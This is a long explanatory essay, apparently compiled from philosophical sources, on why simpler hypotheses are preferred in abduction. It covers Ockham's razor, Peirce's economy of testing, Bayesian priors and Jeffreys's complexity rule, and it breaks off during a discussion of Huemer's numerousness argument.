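# Simplicity in abductive inference: why simpler hypotheses are preferred, and whether the preference can be formalised as a complexity measure

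## What is abduction, and what makes one explanation simpler than another?

Abduction is reasoning from a set of facts to a hypothesis that would explain them. Philosophers usually list it alongside deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, and induction, which in its narrow sense extends observed frequencies to new cases. The reason to favour an abductive conclusion is that it would explain the facts, but it can be false even when all of them are true.

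Most facts have more than one possible explanation, and people tend to favour the simpler one. This preference is called Ockham's razor, after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, although Aristotle had already ranked demonstrations from fewer postulates higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* points out that modern versions of the razor, though popular, have little to do with what Ockham meant. Nearly all of the 25 recent Nobel laureates in economics surveyed for a book on the subject said that simplicity mattered in their own work.

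The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an everyday example. You walk into the kitchen one morning and find a plate with breadcrumbs and butter on it, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton. You conclude that a housemate got up in the night for a snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have arranged the table to make you think someone had a snack. You have no statistics that would exclude either explanation, but both seem contrived compared with the snack. New information, such as a forced window, could still change your mind, whereas adding a premise can't make a valid deduction invalid.

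Philosophers' most common scientific example of abduction is the discovery of Neptune. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was departing from its calculated orbit. The calculation relied on Newton's law of gravitation and on the assumption that the solar system had only the seven planets then known, so at least one of the two had to be wrong. Newton's law had a long record of success, and rejecting it seemed a poor way to explain the motion of one planet. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet instead, and astronomers observed it soon afterwards.

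### Two senses of the word

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist who coined the term, used "abduction" for the stage of inquiry at which hypotheses first arise. In his pattern of reasoning, someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be "a matter of course"; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Deduction then draws testable consequences from A, and induction evaluates A using the test results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reports Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that this pattern cannot be the source of new ideas, because A already appears in the second premise and the reasoner must have thought of it beforehand. Frankfurt considered reading the pattern as a way to select which ideas are worth testing.

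Peirce's pattern admits many hypotheses, including ones that contradict each other. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the example of a burning object going out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory explains this because it holds that burning substances combine with oxygen, which a vacuum lacks. So does the older theory, on which burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, because a vacuum has no air to receive it. Both theories therefore fit the pattern. This is not a great problem when listing hypotheses to test, but deciding which one to believe requires more than Peirce's pattern.

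In its modern sense, abduction is "the inference to the best explanation", which the philosopher Gilbert Harman described in a short 1965 paper. One concludes that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. Harman's account depends on the notion of a best explanation, which is absent from Peirce's writings on abduction. Textbooks have turned the idea into a rule that, given some evidence and a set of candidate explanations, one should infer that the candidate which best explains the evidence is true. Many philosophers find this too strong and would conclude only that the best candidate is "probably true" or "approximately true". Another worry is that the best candidate anyone has thought of may still be a poor explanation.

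Harman listed several considerations for judging which explanation is best, including which hypothesis is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and which explains more. He admitted that there was a problem about the exact nature of these considerations, but did not discuss it further.

### Why fitting the facts is not enough

Someone might hope to do without such considerations and let the evidence decide. Gilbert Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, gives an example that rules this out. You want to know how a quantity Y depends on a quantity X, and you have four repeatable measurements. When X is 1, 3, 4 and 9, Y is 2, 6, 8 and 18. The obvious hypothesis is

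F(X) = 2X.

Now consider

F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9).

At each of the four measured points, one of the brackets is zero, so the added product is zero and the polynomial gives the same value as doubling. Between the points the two differ, sometimes greatly. At X = 7, doubling gives 14, while the polynomial gives 14 + 6 × 4 × 3 × (−2) = −130.

A fifth measurement at X = 7 would presumably rule out the polynomial, but multiplying the added product by (X − 7) gives a new formula that agrees with doubling at all five points. Multiplying the new product by different numbers gives different curves that also fit all five. So infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of measurements, and further measurement can never narrow them to one. The same problem arises outside curve fitting. Dellsén notes that if a theory implies the evidence, so does that theory joined to any other claim,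 even an irrelevant one.

Nobody takes the polynomial seriously, and the natural reason to give is that doubling is simpler and less ad hoc. Here simplicity breaks a tie between hypotheses that fit equally well. In practice, scientists sometimes also accept a worse fit for the sake of simplicity, which is harder to defend. In *Parsimony*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober describes heating a sealed pot and plotting the pressure inside against the temperature. The pressure gauge and thermometer are both slightly inaccurate, so a curve through every point would have to be bumpy, and scientists will sometimes reject it for a smooth curve that misses most of the points by a little.

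### Parsimony and elegance

"Simpler" can mean more parsimonious or more elegant. A hypothesis is parsimonious if few kinds of thing, few things or few causes would have to exist for it to be true. It is elegant if its principles are few and short.

Parsimony is the easier of the two to define. Philosophers usually use a test from W. V. Quine, under which a theory is committed to things of a certain sort if it implies that they exist. A theory that has all of another's commitments and some extra ones is less parsimonious. This test works well when someone removes a part of a theory that explained nothing. More often, each of two rival theories includes something the other lacks, and the test cannot rank them. It also matters whether one counts kinds of thing or individual things. Most of the philosophical literature counts kinds, but it is not obvious what a kind is, or whether a new particle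 built from familiar sub-particles qualifies as one. And a new kind of matter surely needs a stronger case than a new sub-species of spider, although each adds one to the count.

The case of Neptune shows that parsimony and elegance can favour different hypotheses. Adams and Leverrier added a planet and left the laws of celestial mechanics unchanged. An astronomer determined to stop at seven planets could have done so only by complicating the laws until they reproduced the actual path of Uranus. The rule "choose the simpler hypothesis" doesn't settle such a choice until we specify which kind of simplicity we mean. How much the new planet reduced parsimony also depends on whether we count individual things or kinds of thing, since it added one more object to the solar system, but of a kind astronomers already accepted.

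Sometimes both sides in a dispute appeal to Ockham's razor. In experiments where people take food away if they see or hear a chimpanzee reaching for it, chimpanzees choose to reach where the experimenters cannot see them. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes two possible explanations. The chimpanzees may form beliefs about what the experimenter sees, which would explain many different experiments with one ability. Or they may only track behaviour, which everybody agrees they can do. This explanation needs no additional ability, but it needs a separate story for each experiment. Sober concludes that different notions of parsimony can favour different explanations, just as parsimony and elegance can.

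### What the preference recommends

People who agree about which theory is simpler may still disagree about what its simplicity justifies. Occam's razor can be read as an epistemic principle, on which it is rational, other things being equal, to believe the simpler theory. That is reasonable only if simpler theories are more likely to be true. The razor can also be read as a methodological principle, on which it is rational to adopt the simpler theory for working purposes, or to try it first, regardless of how likely it is to be true.

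There are practical reasons for the methodological principle. Simple theories are easier to remember and calculate with, and Peirce argued that testing simple hypotheses early is economical, but none of these reasons bears on whether a theory is true. In a public lecture recorded by PBS Wisconsin, Sober grants that simple theories are beautiful and easy to understand, but asks, in effect, why that matters. Those are facts about us, and the hard problem is how simplicity relates to the way the world is. For example, special relativity makes the same predictions as Lorentz's theory of the ether, a medium supposed to fill space. A physicist who uses relativity because it is more convenient needs only the methodological principle, while one who concludes on grounds of simplicity that there is no ether needs the epistemic principle.

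Harman argued in 1988 that the gap between practical reasons and reasons for belief is smaller than it looks. Simpler hypotheses are easier to use, which gives us a practical reason to accept them. This differs from wishful thinking because we can accept a hypothesis for that reason without wanting it to be true. That is a fair reply to the charge of wishful thinking, but it leaves open whether people who reason this way end up with more true beliefs than people who do not. Harman doubted that we have any independent way to find out.

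The ether example also raises the question of whether, when a theory can do without something, we should say that the thing does not exist or say nothing about it. In a well-known story, probably apocryphal, Napoleon asks Laplace why his treatise on celestial mechanics never mentions God, and Laplace answers that he had no need of that hypothesis. Velasco's *Ockham’s Razors*, a review of Sober's 2015 book on the subject, uses the story to explain Sober's distinction between the razor of silence and the razor of denial. Suppose that nothing you know counts for or against the existence of some thing. Under the razor of silence, you should then have no opinion about whether it exists, while under the razor of denial, you should conclude that there is no such thing. Laplace's reply, taken literally, uses only the razor of silence, while an atheist who quotes it in an argument is using the razor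 of denial. In psychology, B. F. Skinner's methodological behaviourism was silent about inner states, while C. Lloyd Morgan's canon, as Morgan understood it, required denying that an animal has a higher mental faculty when a lower one is enough to explain its behaviour.

Dropping B from a theory that asserts both A and B cannot make the theory less probable, because the probability that A and B are both true is never greater than the probability that A is true. Replacing B with its denial, however, can make the theory less probable. Sober illustrates the difference by counting the causes of an effect: "one or more" is always at least as probable as "two or more", but probability theory doesn't guarantee that "just one" is at least as probable as "just two".

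Velasco doubts that the theorem justifies even silence, and the objection is a good one. "A" and "A and B" do not compete, since one can believe both. The same arithmetic would also favour suspending judgment about anything, because dropping any belief raises the chance that the remaining ones are all true. Silence is also sometimes too cautious. My evidence does not favour any ticket in a large, fair lottery over the others, yet I can reasonably believe that a particular ticket will lose, because it was so unlikely to win to begin with.

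### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows exactly how that starting probability combines with the evidence. For two hypotheses H1 and H2 and some evidence E, it can be written in terms of odds:

P(H1 given E) / P(H2 given E) = [P(E given H1) / P(E given H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

P(H1) is the prior probability of H1, which is how probable it is before considering the evidence. P(E given H1) is its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if H1 were true. The term "likelihood" can be confusing because "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing in ordinary English. Sober illustrates the difference in the lecture by imagining noises coming from the attic and the hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there. The hypothesis has a high likelihood, because bowling gremlins would certainly make a noise, but it is still very improbable because its prior is so low.

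*Inside Ockham's Razor* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo) uses the example of an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Both faults could come from misplaced spring-plugs (A), or the slowness could come from worn gears (B) and the skipping from a winding malfunction (C). Suppose each cause is present in 20% of clocks, independently of the others, and always produces its effects. Every likelihood is then 1, so only the priors matter. The prior of A is 0.2 and the prior of B and C together is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the single cause.

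That calculation leaves open whether other causes are also present. If each explanation also requires the causes it omits to be absent, the comparison is between A without B or C (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128) and B and C without A (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032), and the odds are 4 to 1. Likelihoods would affect the odds if, say, misplaced spring-plugs produced both faults only half the time. The evidence would then be half as probable under the single-cause explanation, and the odds would fall to 2 to 1.

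So far the simpler explanation is winning. It stops winning, in one version, when the causes are common:

| Each cause is present in | Odds, one cause against two: other causes left open | Odds, one cause against two: other causes denied |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | 5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 80% of clocks | 5 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

If each possible defect occurs in four clocks out of five, the absence of a defect is rarer than its presence. An explanation that posits one defect and denies the other two then requires two rare absences, while its rival requires only one. In three studies with 982 participants in the United States, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked people to compare explanations that explicitly stated which causes were absent. Participants tended to ignore the absences, which can lead them to favour the simpler explanation even when the other is more probable. People's preference for a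 simple explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

Under Bayes' rule, simplicity can make a hypothesis more probable given the evidence only by raising its prior or its likelihood. Anyone who thinks it does neither must either give up the epistemic principle or find another role for simplicity, such as improving predictions.

In the clock example, everyone could agree to measure simplicity by counting causes. Harman's two formulas contain no causes, yet we still want to call one of them simpler. We therefore need to ask both what justifies preferring the simpler hypothesis and how to measure a hypothesis's simplicity. The answer to one question constrains the answer to the other, because an argument for preferring hypotheses with few causes may not support preferring hypotheses with short formulas.

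## Should the simplest hypothesis be tested first?

The least demanding defence of simple hypotheses is that they take little effort to test. That would be a reason to test them first even if they were true no more often than complicated ones. Peirce developed this defence in the years around 1900, and it depends on his view that abduction establishes little. In a 1903 Lowell lecture, he said that abduction "commits us to nothing" and merely puts a hypothesis on "our docket of cases to be tried". *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction* (Bellucci and Pietarinen, 2020) quotes a 1905 letter in which he gave the conclusion of an abduction its own grammatical mood, the "investigand": "It is to be inquired whether A is not true."

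Nobody can test every hypothesis that would explain the facts, so we need to decide what order to test them in. In *On the Justification of Abduction*, part of a 1902 grant application, Peirce held that any hypothesis that explains the facts is logically acceptable, and that choosing among the acceptable ones is a matter of economy. He reasoned that we would learn whatever is discoverable sooner or later anyway, so the art of discovery is "purely a question of economics".

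The Lowell lecture lists money, time, thought and energy as the things to economise. If one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the quick one should be tested first, "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less". Peirce used "likelihood" to mean how plausible a hypothesis seems in advance, which is closer to prior probability than to the likelihood in Bayes' rule. He made an exception for extremely improbable hypotheses. If a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would answer, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." Even then, he thought, the improbability mattered only because it made the test a bad use of time.

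Peirce (1901) argued in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* that, for the sake of economy, we should first examine the admissible hypothesis that seems simplest to the human mind. Disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, and in physics there are sometimes infinitely many to consider. One advantage of starting with the simplest is that its consequences are the easiest to deduce and compare with observation, so if it is wrong, we can eliminate it with the least effort.

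How much time is saved by testing the simplest hypothesis first depends on the case. In Harman's example, calculating the polynomial's prediction at X = 7 takes perhaps a minute longer than doubling seven, and a single measurement then tests both formulas. The time saved is trivial, but our preference for doubling is very strong, so saving time can't be the whole explanation for that preference. The argument is stronger when a prediction takes months to calculate or an experiment takes years.

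### An order of testing

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Exactly one of two hypotheses is true. Hypothesis A has a probability of 0.6 and takes 30 days to test, while B has a probability of 0.4 and takes 3 days. You test them one at a time and stop only when a test has confirmed the true one. The expected times are

B first: 3 + 0.6 × 30 = 21 days

A first: 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 31.2 days.

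Testing B first saves about ten days on average, even though B is the less probable hypothesis. B should still go first if its probability is only 0.1, because testing it first then takes an average of 30 days, compared with 30.3 for testing it second.

The same reasoning gives a rule for longer lists. Take two neighbours on a list, X and Y, with probabilities p(X) and p(Y) and testing costs c(X) and c(Y). Let q be the probability that you get as far as this pair without having found the true hypothesis. Swapping X and Y makes no difference to the cost of the earlier tests. It makes no difference to the later ones either, because you reach them only if X and Y have both failed. So we need only compare the expected cost of testing the pair:

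X first: q × c(X) + [q − p(X)] × c(Y)

Y first: q × c(Y) + [q − p(Y)] × c(X)

Subtracting one line from the other shows that X should go first when

p(X) / c(X) > p(Y) / c(Y).

The expected search time is shortest when hypotheses are tested in descending order of probability divided by testing time. Any other order contains a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair shortens the expected search. In the example, the ratio is 0.02 per day for A and about 0.13 for B, so B comes first.

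The rule assumes that at most one hypothesis on the list is true, that every test is conclusive, that the time each test takes does not depend on the order, and that a failed test rules out only the hypothesis tested. It also assumes that you would test even the last hypothesis left. If you were certain that either A or B was true, refuting either one would establish the other, so you would need only one test and should choose the 3-day one whatever the probabilities were.

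Finally, the rule assumes that you know the probabilities, and Peirce doubted that we usually do. In a 1901 paper on ancient history he called likelihoods "treacherous guides" and said that inquirers' attachment to them had wasted more time than anything else. Someone who shares his doubts might treat all the hypotheses as equally probable, and the rule then reduces to starting with the one that takes the fewest resources to test. Peirce praised the scholars who deciphered cuneiform for a similar approach. They took up one or two hypotheses that nobody thought likely, and gained a good deal by refuting them quickly.

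Simplicity is not a term in the formula, so it matters only if it reduces the resources a test needs or makes a hypothesis more probable. A complicated hypothesis that takes few resources to test can go ahead of a simple one that takes many. Programs that diagnose faults make the same kind of trade-off when they consider the resources a test needs.

Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, discusses a faint signal that the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson kept detecting in 1964 and 1965, even when they pointed their antenna at dark sky. One possible source was New York City, which they could test by turning the antenna towards it. Another was the pigeons nesting in the antenna, and testing this meant evicting them and washing away their droppings. A third was a recent nuclear test, which they could rule out only by observing for a long time to see whether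 the signal faded. Mohammadian argues that New York was the best hypothesis to try first because it was the easiest and cheapest to test. That has little to do with whether New York is a simpler explanation than pigeons. All three hypotheses were false, since the signal was radiation left over from the Big Bang, but this doesn't show that it was a mistake to test them first.

### Caution, breadth and incomplexity

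A good test often rules out more than one hypothesis, contrary to what the rule assumes. Peirce's example was the game of twenty questions, in which players ask yes-or-no questions to identify a well-known person or thing that another player has in mind. Twenty questions that each halve the remaining possibilities can pick out one object from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Peirce thought this was more than the number of objects that all educated people know. Guessing the objects one by one would take about half a million guesses on average.

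He concluded that we should break a hypothesis into its smallest logical parts and risk only one at a time, which he called caution. He thought investigators of light should have asked first whether a ray is the same all along its length, and then whether it is the same on all sides. Experiments on the second question would soon have revealed polarisation, and he estimated that this procedure would have saved half a century.

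A cautious hypothesis is simple in the sense that it asserts little. Peirce's next criterion, breadth, can favour a hypothesis that asserts more. A broad hypothesis applies the same explanation to other phenomena. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, was meant to explain the law relating pressure and volume, and physicists then extended it to other phenomena. If such an extension works, researchers don't have to find a separate explanation for each phenomenon. Peirce said only that we have to balance one consideration against another.

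Incomplexity is the criterion closest to what most people mean by simplicity. Peirce valued it because he expected most hypotheses to fail, and we learn more from the failure of a simple one. A good first hypothesis helps with the next, just as a good billiards shot leaves the balls well placed for the next shot. If you suspect that y = a + bx², for example, it may be wise to try y = cx first, because the gaps between that formula and the data will be easier to interpret. Peirce recommended testing the simple hypothesis first even when we expect a more complicated one to be nearer the truth.

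Peirce's own example shows a risk in testing the simplest hypothesis first. He supposed that atomic weights rise by exactly 2½ units from each element to the next, starting from potassium at 39. The early elements mostly fitted to within a unit, but tellurium was 6 units too heavy. Peirce took the misfits as a sign that undiscovered heavier elements had contaminated the samples, though he admitted that chemists had already looked for them in tellurium without success. The simple formula exposed the anomaly but did not lead him to its cause, which is tellurium's mix of isotopes.

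These criteria help to decide where to start, but not how long to continue. Peirce had worked on that question in a short mathematical note of 1879, which is about dividing a budget between research problems. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks one can make a case that it was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Let r be the probable error of a result, meaning the size of error that it has an even chance of exceeding. With independent observations, halving r takes four times as many of them, and further accuracy also becomes less useful. Peirce defined the economic urgency of a problem as the value of a small gain in accuracy divided by its cost, and derived

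urgency = (h/k) × r⁴ / √(a + r²).

Here h reflects the value of accuracy, k is the cost of observations, and a is a constant that behaves like uncertainty from other sources. Urgency varies roughly as r³ when the error r is large and as r⁴ when it is small, so it depends much more on how ignorant we are of a subject than on how expensive the subject is to study. Halving the error reduces the urgency to between an eighth and a sixteenth, whereas halving the cost of observations only doubles it.

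In *Economy of Research*, Peirce advised beginning with the study that yields the most for the effort, continuing until another would yield as much, and then carrying on both. By this reasoning, a rough test of a neglected hypothesis will often be worth more than another refinement of one that people have already studied closely.

### Natural and logical simplicity

Peirce favoured starting with the simplest hypothesis partly because it takes little effort to refute if it is false. He also thought that people have an instinct for guessing correctly, and that the hypotheses it suggests are the ones that seem simple to us. This had become his main reason by 1908, when he was writing and redrafting an essay on the reality of God.

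In those drafts Peirce described changing his mind about Galileo's advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses. For years he had thought Galileo meant the logically simpler one, meaning the one that adds the least to what we have observed. He now had three objections to that reading. It supports no hypothesis, since every hypothesis adds something. For the same reason, it implies that we should be content to record our observations. And every advance in science reveals unexpected complications. He still thought logical simplicity had some value, but he called it "badly secondary" and held that we should prefer the hypothesis that is "facile and natural" to the human mind.

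He had drawn the distinction before 1908. Mohammadian points out that the 1901 paper on ancient history already uses "simplicity" for ease of comprehension and "incomplexity" for a different property, which we can judge only by comparing hypotheses.

The objections are weaker than Peirce thought. The first two count against a rule to add as little as possible, but not if the rule also requires us to explain the facts. In the kitchen example, the rule with that requirement lets us infer a hungry housemate, while without it we would add nothing to the breadcrumbs, jar of jam and empty carton. The third objection is a reason to doubt that logically simple hypotheses are true, but Peirce himself had recommended trying y = cx even when we expect it to be false.

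Natural simplicity depends on the mind as well as on the hypothesis, so it differs from both parsimony and elegance. The midnight-snack hypothesis comes easily to anyone who has shared a kitchen, and we could not discover that by counting the things it posits or the words needed to state it. Natural simplicity is therefore hard to formalise, because a measure of it would have to include what people find easy to think of.

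### Can we trust the guessing instinct?

Peirce's main evidence was how quickly scientists succeed. A physicist who meets a surprising result could blame the positions of the planets, or something the dowager empress of China said a year earlier. There are trillions of possible hypotheses, yet Peirce claimed that a physicist gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses. This would be incredible luck if every hypothesis were equally likely to occur to us. He claimed only that our guesses are right far more often than they would be by chance, not that they are usually right.

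He explained this success by arguing that our minds developed under the laws of nature, so we should expect them to have some tendency to guess those laws. On Mohammadian's account, this tendency helped our ancestors survive, because they could not test every possible belief about hunting or food.

If that is where the instinct came from, it should be reliable only where bad guesses were dangerous. In 1901 Peirce found good evidence for it in just two areas: mechanical forces, including geometry, and the ways in which people and some animals think and feel. He nevertheless suggested trying the simplest hypothesis first in every subject where a very simple one is admissible. This is hard to reconcile with an 1898 lecture where he said that instinct stops giving definite answers as we go deeper below the surface of nature, and that we would have no reason to trust its answers there anyway.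 Mohammadian notes that quantum mechanics and relativity do not rely on common-sense comparisons with medium-sized objects. So the instinct is least trustworthy in some of the subjects where hypotheses are most expensive to test.

The argument also looks circular. K. T. Fann objected in 1970 that the affinity between mind and nature is itself a hypothesis reached by abduction, so Peirce cannot use it to justify abduction. Bellucci and Pietarinen accept that there is a circle but deny that it is vicious. On their reading, Peirce put forward the guessing power as a hypothesis like any other, which we must then test by checking how a sample of past abductions turned out.

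That reply is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the sample. In the 1903 lectures, Peirce reported that later discoveries had let him check his guesses about historical facts five times, and that he had been right each time, against the leading authorities. Five successes reported by the guesser are not much evidence. The history of science is a larger sample, but it is also selective, because historians write more about the guesses that worked than about those that scientists discarded within a day, and nobody has a full count of the failures.

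Peirce had another argument, which does not depend on a record of success. He compared the inquirer to a whist player with three rounds left who can win only if the cards lie in a certain way, and so should lead as though they do. Similarly, if we can learn about nature only by guessing, we should act as though our guesses can succeed. Bellucci and Pietarinen distinguish this "reason of despair" for trusting abduction from its cause, the way our minds evolved. Peirce's argument is a good reason to keep guessing. But unlike the whist player, who knows which arrangement of the cards to hope for, the inquirer has many hypotheses to choose from, and hoping that one of them is true doesn't show that it is the one that feels most natural.

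Instinct is also hard to tell apart from training. A chemist looks for the cause of a surprising result in the test tube before looking at the planets, but chemists have learned a lot about what affects test tubes. Peirce did not mind how much of our ability to guess was inborn and how much was taught. Yet he distrusted likelihoods because they reflect our preconceived ideas, and a trained sense of what is natural reflects them too. If that sense is reliable, much of its reliability may come from evidence we already have and not from simplicity.

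### Generating hypotheses and ranking them

Scholars disagree about whether Peirce's abduction consists in generating hypotheses or in choosing which to test. Mohammadian calls the first view the generative interpretation. Frankfurt's objection that the hypothesis already appears in the premises counts against it. So does Peirce's view that reasoning is deliberate and self-controlled, because an instinctive guess is neither. In 2008 Daniel McKaughan defended the second view, on which abductive reasoning recommends which of the available hypotheses are worth pursuing. This fits Peirce's view of reasoning better, because ranking hypotheses by cost is deliberate. But it leaves the guessing instinct out of abduction, although Peirce called that instinct "the sheet-anchor of science". It also does not easily explain why he thought great discoveries took a Galileo or a Kepler.

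Mohammadian solves this by dividing abduction into two phases. Instinct produces a few plausible hypotheses, and economic rules then put them in order. He argues that an inference can contain an involuntary step, because even in deduction we cannot help seeing that the conclusion follows. His reading fits Peirce's texts better than either of the others, though partly because he treats the famous pattern that begins with "the surprising fact, C" as marginal to Peirce's mature theory. The reading also explains why Peirce had two kinds of simplicity. Natural simplicity affects which hypotheses occur to us, and incomplexity helps us decide which to test first.

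In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup (2017) judges both the generation and the selection of hypotheses by whether they give us hypotheses worth pursuing. That depends on how much we can expect to learn from pursuing a hypothesis and whether this would be a good use of limited resources, so plausibility is only one consideration. Nyrup argues that a hypothesis's power to explain the facts mainly gives us a reason to pursue it, rather than to accept it as established knowledge. If he is right, people who use inference to the best explanation in its textbook form mistake a reason to investigate a hypothesis for a reason to believe it.

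The hypothesis most worth pursuing can differ from the one most worth accepting, as the example with A and B shows. B should be tested first, but A is the better bet before any results come in, because it is still more probable. Deciding to test B does not make it any more likely to be true. Likewise, the advice to test the simplest hypothesis first does not make that hypothesis more likely to be true, even if following the advice limits how often an inquirer has to change their mind.

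Economy of testing also gives no guidance when no test could distinguish between the hypotheses. Any experiment that refuted Lorentz's ether theory would also refute special relativity, and vice versa, so it makes no sense to ask which to test first.

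## Are simpler hypotheses more probable before the evidence comes in?

If two theories make the same predictions, every observation is equally likely under both, so by Bayes' rule no evidence can change the odds between them. Special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions. Anyone who concludes on grounds of simplicity that there is no ether must therefore think that special relativity had the higher prior probability.

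Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, reviewed four defences of parsimony in science. One concerns the likelihood of the evidence. According to the other three, simpler theories are more probable before anyone tests them. Huemer asked whether these defences also work in philosophy, for instance to support physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. He concluded that none of them applies naturally there.

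### The record of simple theories

Science has been very successful at finding truths. According to what Huemer calls the empiricist argument, the best explanation for this success is that scientists' methods tend to lead to the truth. Preferring simple theories is a central part of those methods, so simplicity is probably a mark of truth.

Huemer objects that this argument is circular. It is itself an inference to the best explanation, so it has to rule out other explanations, such as an evil demon arranging for false theories to look true. We reject the demon because it is a bad explanation, but it is hard to say why it is bad without appealing to simplicity or something like it. The argument therefore assumes the preference it is meant to justify.

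A more modest version concerns predictive success instead of truth. William Lycan objected that we cannot check how many true theories are simple, because we use simplicity to decide which theories are true. Cabrera replies in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that we can check what proportion of the theories whose predictions succeeded were simple.

That avoids the circularity, but we need to know how often simple theories succeed compared with complicated ones, rather than what proportion of successful theories were simple. Brenner notes in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics* that simple theories are easier to formulate, so many complicated ones have never been considered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 successful theories were simple. If scientists had tried 900 simple theories and 20 complicated ones, only 10% of the simple theories would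 have succeeded, compared with 50% of the complicated ones. As with Peirce's guesses, the record doesn't include all the failures.

Brenner also doubts that we could learn much about the future from the record. Simple theories might succeed until 2050 and fail afterwards, which would also fit everything we have seen so far. The natural reason to dismiss this possibility is that it is needlessly complicated, but that is circular again because it relies on the preference for simplicity. This objection is less worrying than it looks, since it applies equally to expecting the sun to rise in 2051. The missing count of failures, however, is a problem even for people who are willing to extrapolate from the past.

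### Simplicity as a first principle

In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that a theory's simplicity counts as evidence that it is true, and calls this "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle". An a priori principle can be known without evidence from experience. Brenner points out that Swinburne thinks it very doubtful, given the history of science, that simpler theories have made better predictions. Swinburne also denies that logic or mathematics gives us grounds to expect them to. Because he puts simplicity in the prior, a poor record of prediction would not refute him.

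Swinburne's best argument is that we cannot do without the principle. People say they expect the future to resemble the past, but any future would resemble it in some respects. Swinburne thinks we really expect the future to resemble the past in the simplest respects. Brenner is sympathetic to this view, and suspects that without a preference for simplicity we would struggle to justify our beliefs about other minds or the external world. Yet he knows of no good argument that simplicity leads to truth, except when one theory makes only some of another's claims.

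The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects that such a priori defences can be difficult to tell from no defence. Someone who doubts that simplicity is evidence for truth will not change their mind on hearing that this is an ultimate principle.

Swinburne's argument also does not show which preference for simplicity we need. To expect the sun to rise in 2051, we have to discount patterns that change for no reason on an arbitrary date. It does not follow that a theory with one kind of substance is more probable than a theory with two, or that parsimony has any bearing on the truth.

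### Jeffreys's rule and Popper's objection

Swinburne's principle also doesn't say how much more probable a simpler theory is. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who had worked on the foundations of probability with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, proposed a rule that does. You write a law as a differential equation, which is an equation about rates of change, and calculate

k = order + degree + absolute values of the coefficients.

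The order is the number of times you have to differentiate to get the highest derivative in the equation, and the degree is the power of that derivative. The prior probability of the law is then 2⁻ᵏ, so adding one to k halves it. For three familiar curves the rule gives:

| Curve | Differential equation | k | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a | dy/dx = 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1/8 |
| y = a + bx | d²y/dx² = 0 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1/16 |
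| y = a + bx + cx² | d³y/dx³ = 0 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 1/32 |

If each law of complexity k has a prior of 2⁻ᵏ, the straight line is twice as probable as the parabola. But the priors of rival laws cannot add up to more than 1, and there are more equations at higher values of k. If the number of equations doubled each time k rose by 1, the total prior would be the same at every value of k, and the sum over all k would be infinite. One remedy is to assign 2⁻ᵏ to all the laws of complexity k together and divide it among them.

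Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had a more basic objection. If a straight line y = a + bx is true for some values of a and b, then the parabola y = a + bx + cx² is true for the same values with c = 0. A claim can never be more probable than something it implies, so the line cannot have a higher prior than the parabola. Popper welcomed that result because he valued theories that are easy to refute, and the line is easier to refute.

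Sober (2002) notes in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* that two common descriptions of simplicity conflict here. The line is simpler in the sense that it has two adjustable numbers, while the parabola has three. But the parabola is simpler in the sense that it makes fewer assumptions, because the line also assumes that c, the coefficient of x², is zero.

Jeffreys's defenders can avoid the contradiction by comparing the line with parabolas whose c is not zero. The two hypotheses then exclude each other, and either can have the higher prior. If the line has a probability of 0.6 and the parabolas with a non-zero c have 0.2, then the original parabola hypothesis, which allows c to be zero and so includes the line, has 0.8. This is more than 0.6, as Popper required, but the line is still three times as probable as the parabolas with a non-zero c.

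Sober accepts that this is consistent but finds it implausible. He compares it to dropping a very sharp dart onto a line a mile long. Nobody would think the dart more likely to land exactly at the beginning of the line than somewhere else, and he sees no more reason to think c more likely to be exactly zero than to have any of its other possible values.

The comparison is fair if zero is just one more value that c might have, but sometimes zero is special. Suppose c measures how much the colour of a pendulum affects the time it takes to swing. Most people would think it quite probable that c is exactly zero, because they know of no way for the colour to matter. If c measures the effect of air resistance on a falling ball, anyone who knows about air resistance would expect it to be at least slightly different from zero. The formulas could have the same number of terms in both cases, but we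 know different things about pendulums and falling balls, and Jeffreys's rule takes no account of that knowledge.

### Counting the complicated theories

Huemer's numerousness argument is that complicated theories should have lower priors because there are more of them. He groups equally complex theories together and gives each group roughly the same prior probability, so the more theories a group contains, the smaller each one's share. Positing more things usually allows more theories about what those things are like, so complicated theories should generally get smaller shares.

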